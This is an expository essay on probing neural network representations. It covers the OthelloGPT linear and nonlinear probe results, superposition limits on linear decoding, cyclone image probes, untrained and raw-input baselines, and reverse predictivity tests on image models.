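In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict a legal next move, using 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed the squares played in each game, such as D3 or E3, but did not include the board or the rules.

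The trained model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games does not explain the low error rate. Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4% at every layer, not much better than the 26.7% to 28.9% on an untrained copy of the network. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of 11.3% after the first layer and 1.7% after the seventh. Their error rate stayed above 25% on the untrained copy, so they were not simply computing the board from a random network's activations.

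To find out whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues changed the activations so that the nonlinear probe would report a board with one square altered. They did this by gradient descent:

h ← h − α ∂L/∂h

L is the probe's cross-entropy loss for the altered board and α is the step size. The update works like training the probe, except that it changes the activation h and keeps the probe's weights fixed. They edited h from the fourth layer onwards, because later layers would otherwise restore the original board from unedited activations. For an altered board with N legal moves, they compared those moves with the model's top N predictions and counted both the wrong moves and the missing ones as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 for boards that can't arise in legal play.

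The model therefore contained the board state and used it, but linear probes could not decode it. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same model with the same weights but changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours". A disc was "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The table gives error rates at the best layer.

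| Study | Probe | Labels | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4 |
| Li and colleagues | Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.7 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | 25.0 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.3 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 0.4 |

Labeling a disc as black or white differs by an exclusive-or from labeling it by whether it belongs to the player about to move. Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to that player, and let t be 1 if it is White's turn. The disc is black exactly when m XOR t is 1. A linear probe can read m but can't compute its XOR with t, while a nonlinear probe can do both.

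This also explains why the linear probes for colour were wrong only about a quarter of the time. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data are empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right on 53 + 47/2 = 76.5% of squares. Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends comparing every probe score with a baseline like this one, which can be reached using simple facts about the input. The linear probes for colour scored 75.0% and 79.6%, close to the 76.5% baseline, while the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 99.6%, far above it.

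Nanda and colleagues also edited the board more simply, by adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activation at every layer, scaled by a constant. Flipping a disc this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, similar to the 0.12 achieved by gradient descent with the nonlinear probe. Erasing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. Some of the model's attention heads, which move information between positions, alternated between odd and even moves. This suggests that the model keeps the two players' moves separate as it computes the board.

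*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same probe results with the new labels, with accuracy rising from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% at the last. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tests whether the model held a second linear copy of the board. After the probe's directions were removed from the activations, the accuracy of a newly trained probe fell from 99.4% to 33%, so no other directions carried the same information in linear form.

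### How much depends on the label

The network and the type of probe were the same in 2022 and 2023, and only the labels changed. Li and colleagues' measurements were right, but they showed only that disc colour is not linearly decodable from this model. The broader claim that the board representation is nonlinear depended on colour being the right way to describe a board. In their survey of the linear representation hypothesis, Lee and colleagues use the case to argue that the choice of variable is crucial to whether a representation counts as linear.

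Nanda and colleagues call the mistake "projecting our preconceptions" and illustrate it with an example from physics. A network computes the gravitational force between two objects, and one neuron holds the square of the distance between them. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it is a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law. The choice of label may have little effect on the score. If distances are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, a linear probe for distance on that neuron has an R² of 15/16, or about 0.94, and a researcher might attribute the missing 6% to noise. Angles are a more familiar case. If a layer stores a direction of motion as a point on a circle, a linear probe can recover the sine and cosine exactly but predicts the angle in degrees poorly.

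However, a researcher who is free to relabel the target can always make a probe succeed, because every direction in a layer defines some variable that a linear probe can decode perfectly. "Mine" and "yours" are more convincing than an arbitrary relabelling because they are simple, the rules for legal moves depend on whose disc it is rather than on its colour, and adding the corresponding directions changes the predicted moves as expected. Few variables outside board games have such a clear alternative description, and a researcher whose probe fails may not think of the right one.

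A nonlinear probe partly avoids this problem because it can find a variable even when the researcher does not know how the layer stores it. If it succeeds where a linear probe fails, the information is in the layer. The researcher then needs other evidence, such as the probe's selectivity or a comparison with an untrained network, to judge how much of its accuracy comes from what the probe itself learned to compute.

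### One board, two descriptions

Even a successful linear probe may leave out part of the structure. The Othello probe has 64 × 3 = 192 directions, one for each combination of square and state, and nothing in it relates the direction for "D3 is mine" to the one for "D4 is mine" or "D3 is yours". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that builds all 192 from shared parts. It learns a vector r for each square, a vector f for each state and a linear map from the activation h to a matrix B. The score for a square and a state is

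score = rᵀ B f

A tensor product representation is an older proposal for how a network could store structured information. The network would bind each role r (here a square) to its filler f (here the square's state) with the product rfᵀ, then sum these products. B has the right shape to hold such a sum for the whole board.

With 52 numbers for each square and 2 for each state, the probe was 99% accurate and had 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary linear probe. Redundancy among the 192 directions does not fully explain the saving. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg also compressed the linear probe to about the same number of parameters with truncated singular value decomposition, a standard method, and its accuracy fell to 85%. The compressed probe needed about 50% more parameters to reach 99%.

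The entries of B are weighted sums of the entries of h, so for any one square and state, the score is still linear in h. The new probe is a linear probe with constraints on its weights, so it can't decode anything the old one couldn't. Multiplying its parts together gives directions close to those of the separately trained linear probes. Editing the activations with either the new probe or the old one changed the predicted moves with almost no errors.

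The square vectors also partly reproduce the layout of the board. The row and column distances between two squares explained 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors were. The figure was 24% for a probe trained on random codes for the same boards, so the board statistics and the probe's design account for only some of the layout. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg do not claim that the model itself computes tensor products. The same activations fit both a list of 192 directions and a smaller set of combined parts, and probe accuracy alone isn't enough to choose between them.

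### More features than dimensions

In the exclusive-or example, the layer stores the target variable in a nonlinear form. A linear probe can also fail when the layer stores every variable as a direction but has fewer dimensions than variables. This is called superposition, and many researchers expect it in language models because text involves far more concepts than a layer has dimensions. It can work because only a few of the concepts are present in any one text.

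Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation is the familiar weighted sum of fixed directions, here with the features' strengths z as the weights. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe can recover each strength from the activation. A probe with weights b for feature i reads

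b · h = zᵢ (b · aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ (b · aⱼ)

where aᵢ is the direction of feature i and the sum runs over all the other features. Each of those features disturbs the reading unless b is at right angles to its direction. When there are more features than dimensions, that isn't possible for every probe.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, illustrate the consequence with three factors in two dimensions. A version with convenient numbers shows how it works. Let z₁, z₂ and z₃ lie between 0 and 1, with at most two of them above zero at a time, and let the layer store them along three directions 120 degrees apart:

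h = (z₁ − z₂/2 − z₃/2, (√3/2)(z₂ − z₃))

The probe has to decide whether z₁ is above 0.5. The answer is yes for the factors (0.6, 1, 0), which give h = (0.1, √3/2), and for (0.6, 0, 1), which give h = (0.1, −√3/2). The midpoint of these two activations is (0.1, 0), which the factors (0.1, 0, 0) produce, and for those the answer is no. A straight boundary can't have two points on one side and their midpoint on the other, so no linear probe classifies all three correctly.

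The layer has lost no information. The three directions divide the plane into three sectors, and the sector that contains h determines which factors can be active. Within a sector, a linear formula gives their exact values. A linear probe can't choose the sector because that step is nonlinear.

A normal held-out test can miss this failure. Suppose z₁ and z₃ never occur together in any of the available data. Adding 1/√3 times the second entry of h to the first gives z₁ − z₃, and a probe that compares this with 0.5 classifies every example correctly. But if z₁ and z₃ then occur together, each distributed independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the probe detects only a quarter of the cases in which z₁ is above 0.5, and its accuracy is 62.5%.

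Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested such new combinations on simulated activations with up to 10,000 factors. They compared linear probes with sparse coding, which takes each activation separately and searches for a small set of active factors that would reproduce it. When given the true directions, sparse coding had an accuracy of about 0.97 on unseen combinations, so the activations did contain the information. When it had to learn the directions from data, it scored 0.92 against the linear probe's 0.83 with up to about 500 factors. With many more factors, it learned the directions badly and scored lower than the linear probe.

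It is less clear how common such failures are in real networks. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng prove that if k of m features are active at once, a linear decoder needs a number of dimensions that grows at least as fast as (k²/log k) × log(m/k), while a nonlinear decoder can work with about k log(m/k). For a million concepts with 100 active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that linear decoding needs about 20,000 dimensions and nonlinear decoding about 920. A typical transformer layer has 4,096. The estimates assume that the unknown constants in the formulas are 1, so they show the difference in scale, not a real threshold.

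The bound also applies only to decoders that must keep the error small for every feature on every permitted input. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that average accuracy can behave differently. Vompa (2026) proves in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that, for a given set of active features, about k log m dimensions are enough for linear decoding to succeed with high probability. A probe for one variable on ordinary data may therefore work well in a layer where linear decoding fails for some rare combinations of features.

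The results on real language models fit that milder picture. On eight text-classification tasks using activations from Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding averaged 95.79% and linear probes 95.62%. However, these tests did not hold out any combinations of concepts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public natural-language benchmark that does.

### When stronger probes fail too

If a linear probe fails because of exclusive-or or superposition, a suitable nonlinear decoder should succeed. In *The Perception-Physics Paradox*, Yao, Polesello and colleagues (2026) describe a case where stronger probes also fail. Their benchmark, TC-Bench, pairs infrared satellite images of tropical cyclones from 1980 to 2024 with each storm's central pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. They trained ridge regression probes to predict the pressure from several frozen image models, including DINOv3, CLIP and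 MAE. They kept all images of a storm on the same side of the train/test split and gave moderate and intense storms equal weight.

Every model had a higher error on intense storms, those with a pressure below 980 hectopascals (hPa). Yao and colleagues then tried two nonlinear probes on DINOv3, the model with the best linear results, and applied their standard test to three video models. The table gives the average absolute error divided by the standard deviation of pressure, so guessing the mean would score about 1.

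| Model | Probe | Moderate storms | Intense storms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Multilayer perceptron | 0.382 | 0.473 |
| DINOv3 | Small transformer | 0.284 | 0.503 |
| VideoMAE | Linear | 0.333 | 0.434 |
| X-CLIP | Linear | 0.251 | 0.353 |
| V-JEPA2 | Linear | 0.235 | 0.334 |

This is unlike Othello, where a nonlinear probe on the same activations cut the error from 20% to under 2%. Relabelling is also unlikely to help much, because a multilayer perceptron can convert a linear readout of, say, squared pressure into pressure. For intense storms, changing the network helped more than changing the probe. A linear probe on V-JEPA2 had a lower error than either nonlinear probe on DINOv3, although V-JEPA2 had the advantage of receiving several frames as input.

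The geometry of DINOv3's activations points the same way. Yao and colleagues grouped storms by pressure and measured how many directions the activations in each group varied along, using

effective dimension = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance along one principal direction. Ten equal variances give 10, and a single dominant one gives about 1. The effective dimension fell by about 60% for intense storms, and the average distance between activations fell too. Storms with different pressures were therefore closer together, and a probe had less to tell them apart by. Among the most intense storms, the main direction of variation no longer followed pressure. It seemed to reflect features such as cloud texture and the storm's orientation.

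The images might contain too little information about pressure once a storm has a clear eye. To check this, Yao and colleagues trained a small image network, ResNet-18, from scratch to predict pressure from the pixels. Its error for intense storms was 0.4, lower than that of the probes on the frozen image models. The images therefore contained at least some usable information about pressure that those probes could not use.

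That makes the frozen representation the most likely cause, but it doesn't show how much of the decline the representation explains. Yao and colleagues accept that the pressure records are noisier for strong storms and that the visual differences are subtler, which would hurt any predictor. They report the ResNet's error only for intense storms, so we don't know how much its error grew between the two groups. They also divided the ResNet's errors by the standard deviation of its own test set and the probes' errors by the global standard deviation, which makes the difference between 0.4 and 0.473 hard to interpret.

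Two failed nonlinear probes also do not prove that the information is absent. Activations that lie close together can still be distinct, and a different probe or more training data might separate them. The small transformer did better than the multilayer perceptron on moderate storms and worse on intense ones, so at least one of these probes missed some of the available information. Yao and colleagues do not rule out that other nonlinear probes or further training could recover the pressure, and they conclude that good average scores do not guarantee a usable representation of extreme storms.

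## Would an untrained network or the raw input score as well?

To find out why their probes failed, Yao and colleagues compared them with a network trained on the raw satellite images. A successful probe needs a similar comparison, because its target variable may have been just as easy to decode before training. Researchers use two baselines. An untrained baseline is the same probe fitted to the same architecture with random weights. An input baseline is the same probe fitted to the network's input, such as image pixels or fixed word vectors. If either baseline scores as well as the trained network, the probe's score is not evidence that training made the variable easier to decode.

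### Why random weights can be enough

A linear probe cannot compute the exclusive-or of two bits from the bits themselves, but an untrained layer of a few dozen units can make this possible. Each unit computes a random weighted sum of the bits, adds a random constant and replaces negative results with zero. The four possible inputs will almost certainly have linearly independent activations, so a linear probe on the layer can fit any labelling of them, including exclusive-or. The probe does this by combining the units' random nonlinear functions of the input.

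Continuous variables work the same way. A random feature is a function such as cos(w · x + b), where x is the input and w and b are random. A probe on d random features predicts a weighted sum of d random waves, and with enough waves it can approximate almost any smooth function of the input. Kutluozen and colleagues state this as a proposition, based on a theory that Rahimi and Recht published in 2007. There are two main conditions. Every feature must stay between −K and K, and the target variable z must be an average over all possible random features,

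z(x) = average over ω of β(ω) ψ_ω(x)

where ψ_ω is the feature with random parameters ω, β(ω) is its weight, and the average of β² is at most Q². Q is small if z varies slowly with the input and large if z varies sharply. When the number of features d is at least K²Q²/(εδ), then with probability at least 1 − δ some linear readout has a mean squared error of at most ε.

To prove it, we give each drawn feature the weight β(ω)/d. The prediction is then the average of d independent draws whose expected value is z(x), and its expected squared error is at most K²Q²/d. With K = 1, Q = 3 and a target variance of 1, a 90% chance of an R² of at least 0.95 requires at most 9/(0.05 × 0.1) = 1,800 features. If Q is 6, the bound rises to 7,200.

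The proposition guarantees that a good readout exists, but not that a probe will find it from a limited number of labelled examples. The number of features needed can also be impossibly large. *On the Approximation Capabilities of ReLU Neural Networks and Random ReLU Features* (Sun and Gilbert, 2018) proves a universality theorem for random features of the kind in the exclusive-or example. It also proves that functions composed of simpler functions, which multi-layer networks approximate efficiently, can be much harder for random features to approximate. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019) proves that approximating even a single unit of an ordinary network can require the number of random features or the size of their weights to grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Theory therefore gives a reason to run the untrained baseline,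 but it doesn't predict the score for a particular variable and a layer of 768 entries.

### Untrained language encoders in 2018

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared trained and untrained LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that read a sentence word by word. They trained the first group on four tasks, including language modelling and translation, and gave the second random weights between −0.1 and 0.1. Their probes had a hidden layer of 1,000 units, so they were not linear. The probes predicted part-of-speech tags and supertags, a set of 1,327 finer labels that also describe how a word combines with others.

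The table shows percent accuracy at the better of two recurrent layers. The trained network is a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences. The last column shows the accuracy of a rule that assigns each word its most frequent tag in the probe's training data.

| Labels | Probe training data used | Trained | Untrained | Most frequent tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 96.9 | 93.7 | 89.9 |
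| Part of speech | 10% | 96.1 | 90.5 | 88.6 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 94.8 | 74.5 | 81.8 |
| Supertags | 100% | 93.1 | 85.4 | 71.6 |
| Supertags | 10% | 90.1 | 77.0 | 68.3 |
| Supertags | 1% | 83.9 | 60.9 | 62.3 |

With all the labelled data, the trained network was only 3 points ahead of the untrained one at tagging parts of speech. With 1% of the data it was 20 points ahead, and the untrained network did worse than the simple rule. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of examples could memorise combinations of neighbouring words and their tags, because even a random recurrent layer mixes information from nearby words. They then trained probes to name a neighbouring word from a single activation, and the untrained networks beat every trained one. The trained networks were better at tagging even though they kept less information about the neighbouring words, which suggests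 they had learned something about syntax.

The baseline also changed how two other results looked. Autoencoders, which Zhang and Bowman trained to reproduce their input sentence, scored lower than the untrained network when the probes had all the data. In nearly all the trained networks, parts of speech were easier to decode from the first recurrent layer than from the second, but the untrained networks had the same pattern, so it may come from the architecture rather than from training.

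### A hundred untrained copies

A single untrained copy gives only one score, and different random weights would give another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends probing many copies and calculating

p = (1 + number of untrained copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (1 + number of untrained copies)

With 100 copies, p can be as low as 0.0099. With 20 it can't go below 0.048. (The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond.)

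The paper applies the test to three linear probes. One predicted whether a film review was positive from the average activation in each layer of BERT, using 1,000 sentences. The probe did far better than guessing on every layer, but its results were not statistically distinguishable from those on the 100 random copies for any layer. The difference grew towards the later layers, so training may have had an effect that this test was too weak to detect.

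For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers score higher than the random copies. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack the information. Much of it is already linearly decodable from the vectors for single tokens, and it remains decodable after passing through random layers.

The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The baseline copies of the model had random transformer layers but kept the trained token vectors. Those vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45. R² fell to about 0.38 by the end of the network with random layers, and was somewhat higher with trained layers. The difference was small but far outside the spread of the random copies. If the token vectors had also been random, the comparison would have measured the effect of all the training, and a reader might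 have credited the layers with geographic information that was already in the token vectors.

### Decoding a posterior from copied inputs

An input baseline is especially important when the input determines the target exactly. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, studied one such target, the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of each possible value of a hidden quantity given the evidence. Earlier researchers had interpreted its decodability as evidence of a sophisticated computation. Orhan and Ma had argued in 2017 that ordinary networks come to represent posteriors when they learn to make good estimates from noisy evidence, even without being trained to output probabilities.

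Kalburge and Lengyel's networks received the activity of two groups of 50 simulated neurons. Each neuron responded most strongly to its own preferred stimulus value, and the overall strength of each group's response varied from trial to trial. The networks had a hidden layer of 200 units and a single output. In the cue-combination task, both groups responded to the same stimulus, which the network had to estimate. In the coordinate-transformation task, each group responded to its own stimulus, and the network had to estimate the sum of the two. After training, nonlinear probes could decode the posterior from the hidden layer.

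However, the posterior was also decodable from a "copycat" network whose hidden layer copied the input. Kalburge and Lengyel call the mistake of inferring Bayesian computation from such a result the readout fallacy. The same problem affects a more demanding test by Orhan and Ma, who froze a network trained on two cues and attached its hidden layer to a larger network with a third cue. The larger network combined all three cues optimally, but the copycat's hidden layer would have worked just as well.

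To tell the two cases apart, Kalburge and Lengyel trained another probe to reconstruct the input from the hidden layer. This probe should do badly on a layer that has replaced the input with the posterior, and it did do badly on a comparison network they built to hold only the posterior. Most of the trained networks kept roughly as much information about the input as the copycat did. *Probabilistic representations fail to emerge in task-optimized neural networks* (2025), an earlier version of the study, found no adequate compression at any of three scales of starting weights.

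The linear probes show why both baselines are needed. In cue combination, the logarithm of the posterior is a weighted sum of the input neurons' activity, so a linear probe works on the copycat and its success on a trained network is uninformative. In coordinate transformation, the posterior was easier to decode linearly from the trained network than from the copycat, but training may not be the reason, because the gap between the linear and nonlinear probes was not significantly different from the gap in untrained networks.

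A network could compute a posterior and still keep its input for other purposes, so requiring it to discard the input is a strict standard. Kalburge and Lengyel allow for this with a "weak" probabilistic representation, in which a linear readout gives the posterior and is unaffected by whatever else the layer holds. They found no consistent evidence of such representations either, including in recurrent networks that tracked a changing quantity over 40 time steps.

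### Predicting the activations from the variable

A trained network that beats both baselines has made the variable easier to decode, but the variable may still account for very little of the variation in the layer. Suppose an activation has ten independent entries, each with variance 1, and the first entry is the target variable z. A linear probe that gives the first entry a weight of 1 and the others 0 predicts z with an R² of 1. A regression in the other direction, from z to all ten entries, predicts the first entry perfectly and the other nine no better than their means would. Since z accounts for 1 of the 10 units of variance, the overall R² of this reverse regression is 0.1.

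This measure is called reverse predictivity:

reverse R² = 1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

where h is the activation, ĥ the best linear prediction of it from the target variables, and h̄ the mean activation. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, introduced it to compare image networks with brains. The networks' units predicted about half the variance in neurons of the macaque inferior temporal cortex, which helps monkeys recognise objects, but those neurons predicted many of the units poorly. Predictions between one monkey's neurons and another's worked about equally well in both directions. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the parts of the networks that matched the neurons were also better at predicting behaviour.

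Kutluozen and colleagues replaced the neurons with the known variables that generate an image, such as the positions of objects. They define a linear world model of these variables as a representation of the form

h = Wz + μ + ε

where z holds the variables, rescaled to be uncorrelated with a variance of 1, μ is a constant, and ε is the part of the activation that is uncorrelated with them. The total variance of ε may be at most σ² times the variance that the variables account for. If it is exactly σ² times as large, the reverse R² is 1/(1 + σ²), so σ² is 9 in the ten-entry example. This is much narrower than the usual idea of a world model. It requires the chosen variables to dominate the activations linearly, and it doesn't involve the rules by which the variables change.

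They propose three tests. The reverse R² comes with a ceiling, because r independent variables can't account for more variance than the r largest principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most). The ceiling is

C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

where the λs are the variances of the components, from largest to smallest. In the ten-entry example the ceiling is also 0.1, so z has all the variance a single variable could have. Now shrink the first entry to a tenth of its size, which leaves it with a variance of 0.01. The forward R² is still 1, but the reverse R² is 0.001 against a ceiling of 0.11.

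Spectral concentration measures whether the variables are found in the leading components. It takes the r largest components, rescales each to a variance of 1, and averages the share of each component's variance that a linear function of the variables explains. The remaining test, transfer, measures whether a probe trained on images in one visual style works on images in another.

### Two networks with a forward R² of 1

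Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the tests on a simulation with two hidden variables, each between −1 and 1. They passed the variables through 256 random cosine functions, then through a small network that they either trained to output the variables or left untrained. For the untrained network, forward R² rose with width and was close to 1 from about 100 units. At 1,024 units, it was 1.000 with or without training.

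The reverse R² was about 0.2 for the untrained network and 0.99 for a trained one. The trained network's activations lay on a plane, and their two largest components held 99.6% of the variance. The untrained network's activations lay on a curved surface, but the variables could still be decoded from them.

The figure of 0.99 depended on weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. A network that stores a variable along a low-variance direction needs large weights to read it out, and weight decay discourages this. Without weight decay, the network output the variables it was trained to output just as accurately, but its reverse R² was 0.78. The lower score therefore can't mean that it had learned the variables less well.

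The networks differed less clearly in their ceiling and spectral concentration. The untrained network's two largest components held about 25% of its variance, so its ceiling was about 0.25, and a reverse R² of 0.2 is roughly four fifths of that. Its spectral concentration was 0.71 at the same width.

### DINOv3 on SVG-World

To probe real networks, Kutluozen and colleagues built SVG-World, a set of computer-drawn scenes with four people and two animals. Each scene comes in two styles, AquaWorld (with a dolphin and a turtle) and WestWorld (with two horses), with 10,000 images in each style. The same 32 numbers, 20 of which vary, determine the scene in both styles. The probes predicted the 12 numbers that give the objects' positions.

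The first comparison used the base version of DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, and a fixed ridge penalty of 1. The forward R² was 0.88 for the trained network and 0.33 for the same architecture with random weights. When cross-validation chose the penalty, the scores were 0.91 and 0.66, so more than half of the original gap came from the fixed penalty. Untrained networks had 14 to 29 times less variance in their activations, so their probes needed larger weights, which the fixed penalty shrank too much. A comparison with an untrained network is fair only if researchers tune both probes equally carefully.

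In the following table, the number before each slash is for the trained network and the number after it is for the untrained one. All penalties were chosen by cross-validation, and the scores are averages over the two styles.

| Network (entries per activation) | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Correlation in the other style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 small (384) | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
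| DINOv3 base (768) | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3 large (1,024) | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| CLIP (768) | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 (2,048) | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.325 / 0.220 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

The untrained DINOv3 networks' forward R² rises from 0.45 to 0.74 as they get wider, which is consistent with the random-features proposition, though the larger versions differ in other ways too. The trained networks improve much less, so the gap between trained and untrained shrinks from 0.41 to 0.17. The untrained ResNet-50 scores slightly higher than the trained one, but Kutluozen and colleagues leave ResNet-50 out of their main counts because its normalisation layers rely on statistics that an untrained copy doesn't have.

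Reverse R² gives a much larger contrast between trained and untrained networks. All six transformers tested, including two not in the table, scored well above their untrained copies. But none came close to a linear world model, and the base DINOv3 reached only 31% of the variance that its ceiling allowed.

The benefit of training also depended on what the probe had to predict. With the fixed penalty, the forward R² for people was 0.89 with training and 0.41 without it, and for the smaller animals 0.87 and 0.17. In a simpler set of images of single cartoon faces, the untrained network had an R² above 0.85 for the face's position, size and skin colour. For the eyes and mouth, its R² was at most 0.23, compared with 0.67 to 0.99 for the trained network. A large object changes many pixels as it moves, and random layers preserve that signal. An untrained baseline for one variable is therefore a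 poor guide to the baseline for another.

The input baseline is even harder to beat. A linear probe on the pixels of each image, shrunk to 32 × 32, had a forward R² of 0.995 on SVG-World, higher than any network in the table. The reverse R² for pixels was 0.166, or 42% of the ceiling, a larger share than for any DINOv3 network in the table. The pixel probe had 3,072 inputs, and every person and animal stays in its own lane, which makes position unusually easy to read from pixels. Even so, DINOv3's score of 0.91 is not evidence that it made position more linearly decodable than it was in the image.

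Kutluozen and colleagues consider transfer between styles the strongest sign of learned structure. When a probe on the base DINOv3 was trained on positions in one style and tested on the other, its predictions correlated with the true positions at 0.38 one way and 0.53 the other way, compared with 0.07 and 0.10 for untrained copies. Pixels had no transfer score. However, the transferred predictions had the wrong scale, and their R² was −58.8. Rescaling them with half of the target images raised R² to 0.16 and 0.31. The probe's directions carried over in part, but the probe was not usable in the new style without new labels. The untrained copies of CLIP and ResNet-50 also transferred well, so a good transfer score needs its own untrained baseline.

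### Where the comparison reverses

The tests often gave conflicting results on three standard image sets, in which each image shows a single object against a plain background. Results for the base version of DINOv3 and CLIP are again before the slash, and those for their untrained copies are after it.

| Images | Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | DINOv3 | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
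| dSprites | CLIP | 0.30 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.09 | 0.25 / 0.20 |
| 3D Shapes | DINOv3 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
| 3D Shapes | CLIP | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.15 / 0.90 | 0.25 / 0.91 |
| MPI3D | DINOv3 | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |
| MPI3D | CLIP | 0.76 / 0.51 | 0.14 / 0.09 | 0.41 / 0.09 |

In four of the six rows, the untrained network has the higher reverse R². Most of these untrained networks varied along very few directions. On dSprites, the untrained DINOv3 had an effective dimension of only 1.9. The object's position, size and colour also account for much of the variation in the pixels, and on 3D Shapes the pixels had a reverse R² of 0.84. A random network that stays close to its input can therefore score similarly without learning anything. Dividing by the ceiling puts the trained DINOv3 ahead again on MPI3D but makes little difference on dSprites and 3D Shapes.

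Comparisons with the raw input were also mixed. Pixels had a forward R² of 0.50 on dSprites and 0.998 on 3D Shapes, above both trained networks. On MPI3D they scored 0.64, below both trained networks.

The result can even depend on how researchers code the variables. On 3D Shapes, the trained DINOv3's reverse R² was 0.56 lower than the untrained copy's when cyclic variables were coded as points on a circle, but 0.08 higher when they were coded as positions on a scale from 0 to 1. On MPI3D, the trained CLIP scored 0.06 higher than its untrained copy with the circle coding but 0.21 lower with the 0-to-1 coding. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that reverse R² is defined only for a particular set of variables in a particular coding and does not measure a network's quality.

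The result was clearer for photographs. On 20,000 celebrity portraits with 40 yes-or-no labels, the trained networks reached 28% to 36% of their ceilings, and the untrained ones reached 7% to 11%.

### What a low reverse score rules out

A low reverse R² means that the chosen variables don't linearly account for most of the variation in the layer, but the layer may still represent them accurately. In the ten-entry example, the other nine entries could be nine other physical quantities, each stored as accurately as z. If a researcher added them to the set of target variables, the reverse R² would rise from 0.1 to 1 without any change to the network.

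A layer that encodes a variable along a curve can also score low. Suppose a layer has two entries, the sine and cosine of an angle θ, with θ evenly distributed between −π and π. The layer stores the angle exactly and nothing else. The best linear prediction from θ accounts for 3/π², or about 30%, of the layer's variance, so the reverse R² is 0.30. If the target variables are the sine and cosine instead, the reverse R² is 1. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that their variance-based tests underweight variables stored in superposition or along directions with little variance.

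A network can use a variable that accounts for little of the variance in its activations. *Representation biases* (2025) describes networks trained to classify inputs by two independent features, an easy one that was a linear function of the input and a hard one that was nonlinear. Both classifications were linear readouts from the same last hidden layer. The easy feature accounted for more than 50% of that layer's variance and the hard one for only about 5%. A reverse score for the hard feature would be low even though half of the training task depended on it. The same could happen to speed if it is harder to compute from video than brightness.

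A variable's share of the variance may still matter. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that these biases change which features a model uses when it learns a further classification task. Kutluozen and colleagues go further and argue that when a variable has only a small share of the variance, the structure that the probe ignores may control what the network does under new conditions. They expect interventions along such a probe's direction to work on familiar data and degrade on unfamiliar data, but they haven't tested this.

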